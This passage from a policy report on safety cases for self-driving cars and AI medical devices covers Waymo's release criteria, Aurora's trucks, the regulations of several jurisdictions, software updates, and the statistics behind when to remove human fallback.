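By the rule of three, the car could still miss 0.1% of buses and leave too early in another 0.1% of encounters. The assistants could be wrong 1% of the time, but the car consults them in only 5% of encounters, which adds 0.05%. The total is 0.25%, or 1 in 400, so the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though no test produced a failure. If the fleet met 200 stopped buses each school day, it could illegally pass one every other school day. Each of the three bounds has 95% confidence, so the total has only about 85%.

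The company has to act on the known gap, because writing it down does not protect anyone by itself. It could test the car in low sun, keep its cars off bus routes when the sun is low, or keep a safety driver for those trips.

A safety case also needs to address what engineers call defeaters, which are facts that would undermine its argument. The Waymo update that led some cars to drive past school buses created one, because any earlier tests of whether the cars waited for buses had been run on software that was no longer in use. If the safety case records the software version behind each piece of evidence, the company can tell which tests it has to repeat after an update.

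*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes limits on overall risk from limits for particular scenarios, such as a stopped bus. If a safety case relies only on an overall limit, a good average can hide a high risk in one scenario. But scenario limits cover only listed scenarios, so the company must also argue that the unlisted ones are rare or mild enough.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

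Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, decides whether to release new software or expand its service. The company reviews twelve criteria. Six concern how the car drives:

- how well it avoids collisions that others start, compared with a model of an attentive driver
- its predicted crash rate, compared with that of human drivers
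- how often it blocks traffic or gets stranded
- whether it obeys traffic law
- how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it handles situations that could cause severe injuries, including how often new ones turn up

Five others cover engineering work, such as finding hazards, fixing bugs and defending against hackers. The last is whether Waymo can detect problems on the road and suspend service in time.

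Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board can cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles between cities and release the software in stages. Waymo sets the target for each criterion before the review starts, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing the results.

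Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They also think it is currently impossible to add up all the risks numerically, so the board uses judgement to weigh the twelve results. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past. The published guidelines therefore leave open whether strong results elsewhere could outweigh a weak one for cyclists. To show that its cars were "no worse anywhere", a company would need some criteria that nothing else could outweigh.

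Waymo's list already included traffic law and blocked traffic before its cars passed school buses and stopped at dark junctions in San Francisco. The targets may have been too lax, the tests may have missed those conditions, or the board may have accepted the risk. Outsiders can't tell which because they don't have the targets or the results.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, made completing its safety case a condition for removing the driver. The top claim in its published framework is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the truck drives well, stays safe when something breaks, keeps improving, and withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

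In April 2025 Aurora declared its safety case complete for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, and began deliveries without a driver. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora moved an observer into the seat but maintained that its testing and safety case showed this was unnecessary. It said the software would still do all the driving.

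Two companies with a stake in the same truck disagreed about whether it could run with an empty driver's seat. Nobody had reported a crash, so the dispute was about the evidence, and the public could not check either company's view. Aurora's framework lists the claims the company set out to prove but doesn't show how well it proved them.

### Who checks the argument

A company usually writes the safety case for its own product, and its staff may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for flaws. A well-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review three years later, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the design flaws behind the fire.

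Waymo tries to limit this bias by having a separate team of safety specialists write the safety case and someone from outside both that team and the testing team review it, though all of these people work for Waymo.

It is also hard to know how much confidence a finished safety case deserves. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several self-driving companies, found no generally effective method for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. One participant laid out safety arguments in a formal notation, which can reveal a missing step but doesn't establish what overall level of safety is acceptable. The participant still found that level difficult to determine.

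The *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, gives regulators 34 yes-or-no questions that require no engineering degree. The questions include whether competent independent auditors have passed the safety case and whether the company has disclosed significant risks that it has not reduced. Others cover what the car does just after a collision, which the tests of Cruise's cars had missed, and what it does when it loses its network connection.

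The checklist would help a small agency find missing evidence. But a company could answer every question satisfactorily without showing how often its cars fail, and none of the questions covers what happens to the approval after a software update. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the company.

Companies have legitimate secrets, but they could publish their safety claims, pass marks and known gaps without releasing any code. After an incident, they could also report which claim was false, so that outsiders could judge whether they had corrected the safety argument or only fixed the fault.

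### Five sets of rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving that requires a safety case, an audited safety management system and continued reporting after approval. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations' (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. The forum also established a parallel global technical regulation in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries that use that version, such as the United States, still have to write it into their own law.

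Britain's rules are also unfinished. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026) proposed ten principles for deciding whether a car can drive itself. California's new rules received final approval on 28 April 2026, and the state is phasing in some provisions. The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the current version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) dates from 24 March 2026.

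In the United States, most AI medical devices go through the 510(k) route, which compares them with a product already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

| | UN regulation | British draft | California | EU | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted by the forum, not in force | Draft | In force, some parts phased in | In force | In force |
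| Yardstick | Competent and careful human driver | Careful and competent human driver, and safer roads overall | No "unreasonable risk" | Human driving in comparable transport | Similar device on sale, or evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| Subgroups | No set margin | No "disproportionate" rise in risk for any group | No set margin | No set margin | Depends on the device |
| New conditions | Safety case for the stated operating domain | Data must suit British roads and drivers | New approval and more test miles | Risk criteria for the operating domain | New application, unless a pre-agreed plan applies |
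| Rare events | Simulation, track and road tests | Must anticipate hazards, no numerical target | Safety case | Scenario tests and simulation | Mostly reports after sale |
| Outside checking | Audit and approval authority | Type approval, then the transport secretary | State agency, outside experts optional | National approval authority | FDA review |
| After approval | Monitoring, reporting and data recording | Yearly fleet report, investigations and penalties | Reports of crashes, stranded cars and system failures | Monitoring and reporting | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |

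None of these rules uses the performance of the human and machine together as its general benchmark. California comes closest in practice because it requires companies to test with a safety driver before testing without one, but it does not require them to compare the two stages.

Manufacturers also have much discretion in interpreting "competent and careful". Under draft UN guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, companies explain how they apply the comparison, and no method counts as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with quite different tests.

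The EU rules come closest to setting a numerical threshold. As adopted in 2022, they included a footnote that suggested one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate that RAND used. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times Waymo's total. A manufacturer can use another measure if it justifies the choice. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that it remains unclear how companies should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

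Britain's draft is the most explicit about groups of road users, but its wording is weaker than its stated aim. The department writes that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. Under the principle itself, cars would only have to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group, and nobody has defined "disproportionate".

The British principles also leave out cyber security, the ability to explain the car's decisions, passenger wellbeing, software updates and learning from incidents. The department plans to cover most of these elsewhere, for example in the conditions attached to each authorisation. That is reasonable if those other rules are ready in time, but software updates affect whether the original evidence still applies, so they belong in the approval decision.

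### What California's mileage minimums show

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy trucks, each stage takes 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which can come from other states. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state sets a mileage minimum.

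At the human rate of about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver would average 0.4 crashes in 100,000 miles. A fleet five times as dangerous would still have about a 14% chance of completing that distance without a crash, and the 100,000-mile minimum doesn't require a crash-free record. The minimum is better understood as a way to give the state some data and keep companies from skipping the supervised stage than as a test of safety.

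The decision depends on the safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), it must cover at least 14 areas and satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term. This lets the DMV consider evidence that no formula could combine, but companies can't know in advance what standard they must meet, and the public can't check whether the DMV applied it consistently.

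### Software updates and new cities

A safety case describes one version of a system in one operating domain. When either changes, only some of the evidence carries over. In the school bus example, the company could sort the evidence like this.

| Evidence | After a software update | In a new city |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises buses | Run the new version on the stored recordings | Add recordings of local buses, streets and light |
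| The car waits | Repeat the simulations and some track tests | Check the state's law, then test any difference |
| Assistants answer correctly | Keep, unless the update changes what they see | Test them on local scenes |
| The fleet's past crash rate | Keep only as background until the new version has its own record | Start a separate local record |

HORIBA MIRA (2023) notes that some parts of a safety case are specific to a location, such as a review of hazardous stretches of a route. It recommends doing much of the full-system testing on the route where the vehicles will run. This approach suits a shuttle bus better than a robotaxi, which may use every street in a city.

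In California, a company that deploys autonomous vehicles needs a new approval for seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, different hours and a top speed increase of more than 15 miles per hour. According to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must update its safety case and, for most cars, drive another 25,000 test miles. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day could cover that distance in five days.

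Software updates are not on the list, so a company needs new approval to start operating an hour earlier in the morning but may not need it to replace the software that predicts pedestrians' movements. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) promises the same internal review before safety-relevant updates as before new areas or vehicles, but Waymo decides which updates are safety-relevant. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has not yet finished its work on system updates and the thresholds for them.

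Requiring approval for every update would delay repairs. The FDA's compromise for medical software is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change, what results it must achieve and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a company couldn't use a plan to turn software that advises a doctor into software that replaces one.

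Regulators could adapt this to cars, but the plan would have to cover side effects. Testing only the changed part would have missed Waymo's school bus fault. The company should repeat every test that the case for removing the driver depends on.

### When to bring the human back

An approval should also state what would end it. California can restrict a permit without cancelling it by reducing a company's fleet, area or hours, or by ordering a test driver or support worker back into the car. It can do so immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, and it lifts the restriction once it is satisfied from the company's data that the problem is fixed. It can also immediately suspend any cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. These powers let the state respond to one failure without ending the whole service.

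The rules don't specify how many crashes or violations would trigger such an order. A threshold based on crashes alone would react slowly. Suppose a regulator accepts one serious crash per 10 million miles, and a fleet drives 40 million miles in ten weeks. At the accepted rate, the fleet would average four serious crashes in that time. If the regulator orders drivers back after nine, a fleet crashing at the accepted rate will trigger the order about 2% of the time. A fleet with twice that rate will trigger it only 41% of the time, and one with three times the rate will trigger it 84% of the time.

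The regulator also needs triggers, tied to the claims in the safety case, for restricting the system or restoring human fallback. If the company claimed that its cars almost never pass a stopped school bus, two violations in a week should be enough to require it to keep the cars away from school buses, or put drivers back, until it finds the cause. This is faster than waiting for a crash, and it restores human fallback only where the safety case has failed. A clinic could likewise return one age group's scans to its radiologists after the system misses several cancers in that group.

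Bringing the human back has to be physically possible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum amended about 90 other regulations along with its new one, partly to allow for vehicles without driver controls. A safety driver couldn't drive those vehicles, so the only immediate fallback is to stop the service, and the operator has to show that passengers could manage without it.

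### The dispute over a higher bar

In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it. When the Department for Transport asked again in 2025, several respondents thought it was too low. They argued that it is not an especially high standard for people, and that machines don't get tired or distracted. The department cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support for automated vehicles.

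Developers replied that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent", and that such a standard would be unmeasurable, unrealistic and in conflict with the UN rules. The department largely agreed, and added that extra requirements would delay the safety benefits. One respondent also warned that overly cautious cars might provoke other drivers to drive aggressively.

The objection about measurement also applies to the lower standard, which weakens it. The department acknowledges that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. It chose to assess behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, and assumes that cars which behave well will have few enough crashes. That may be true, but a car can pass a driving examination and still fail in conditions the examination didn't cover.

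A stricter standard could be as measurable as the present one. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two driver models from an earlier UN regulation, which separate preventable motorway collisions from unpreventable ones. A regulator could require a car to avoid every collision that such a model avoids, plus a stated share of the collisions the model fails to avoid. The result would depend on the model and the choice of scenarios, as would any comparison with an imaginary careful driver.

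The department's reasons for rejecting a numerical target on crashes are stronger. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results, crash records vary in quality between regions, and the government would have to decide before the outcome was known. A numerical target could still apply after approval, once the fleet has driven far enough. The transport secretary must report on the fleet's performance every year anyway.

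### Lives lost by waiting

The argument about delay draws heavily on *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves. They modelled American road deaths over several decades under different policies. One allowed automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures they examined, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

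A simplified version shows what drives the result. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars take over a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer save 800 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer save 6,000. If the better cars arrive after five years whichever policy the government chooses, releasing the early cars saves 4,000 lives in the meantime. If experience on the road also makes the better cars available a year sooner, releasing the early cars saves another 5,200.

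But if an early crash turns the public against automated cars and delays the better ones by eight months, the delay cancels out the 4,000 lives saved. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding after it handled one crash badly, but Waymo kept expanding, so a backlash against one company doesn't necessarily stop the others.

The model also assumes that the first cars are 10% safer. Showing this for deaths would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula in the section on statistical theory. If the cars were as likely to be 10% more dangerous as 10% safer, the expected benefit of releasing them would be zero, apart from what the company learned. The case for not waiting is strong when good evidence points to a large improvement, as Waymo's record does for serious injuries in the cities where it drives. It is weak for a new company with 100,000 test miles.

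The total number of deaths doesn't show who dies. Kalra and Groves were comparing policies for the whole country, where the total matters a great deal, but a regulator deciding whether to remove a safety driver also needs to know whether pedestrians are worse off.

An automated system can be useful while it still has human fallback. A robotaxi with a safety driver still carries passengers, and mammography software with a radiologist still helps to find cancer. Delaying the removal of fallback means continuing to pay those workers, which makes some trips or examinations unaffordable. Where staff are so scarce that patients go without any examination, as many people with diabetes do, the delay can lead to blindness or death. A few more months of supervised running are easier to justify where the service already reaches everyone, because the delay mostly uses money and staff time.
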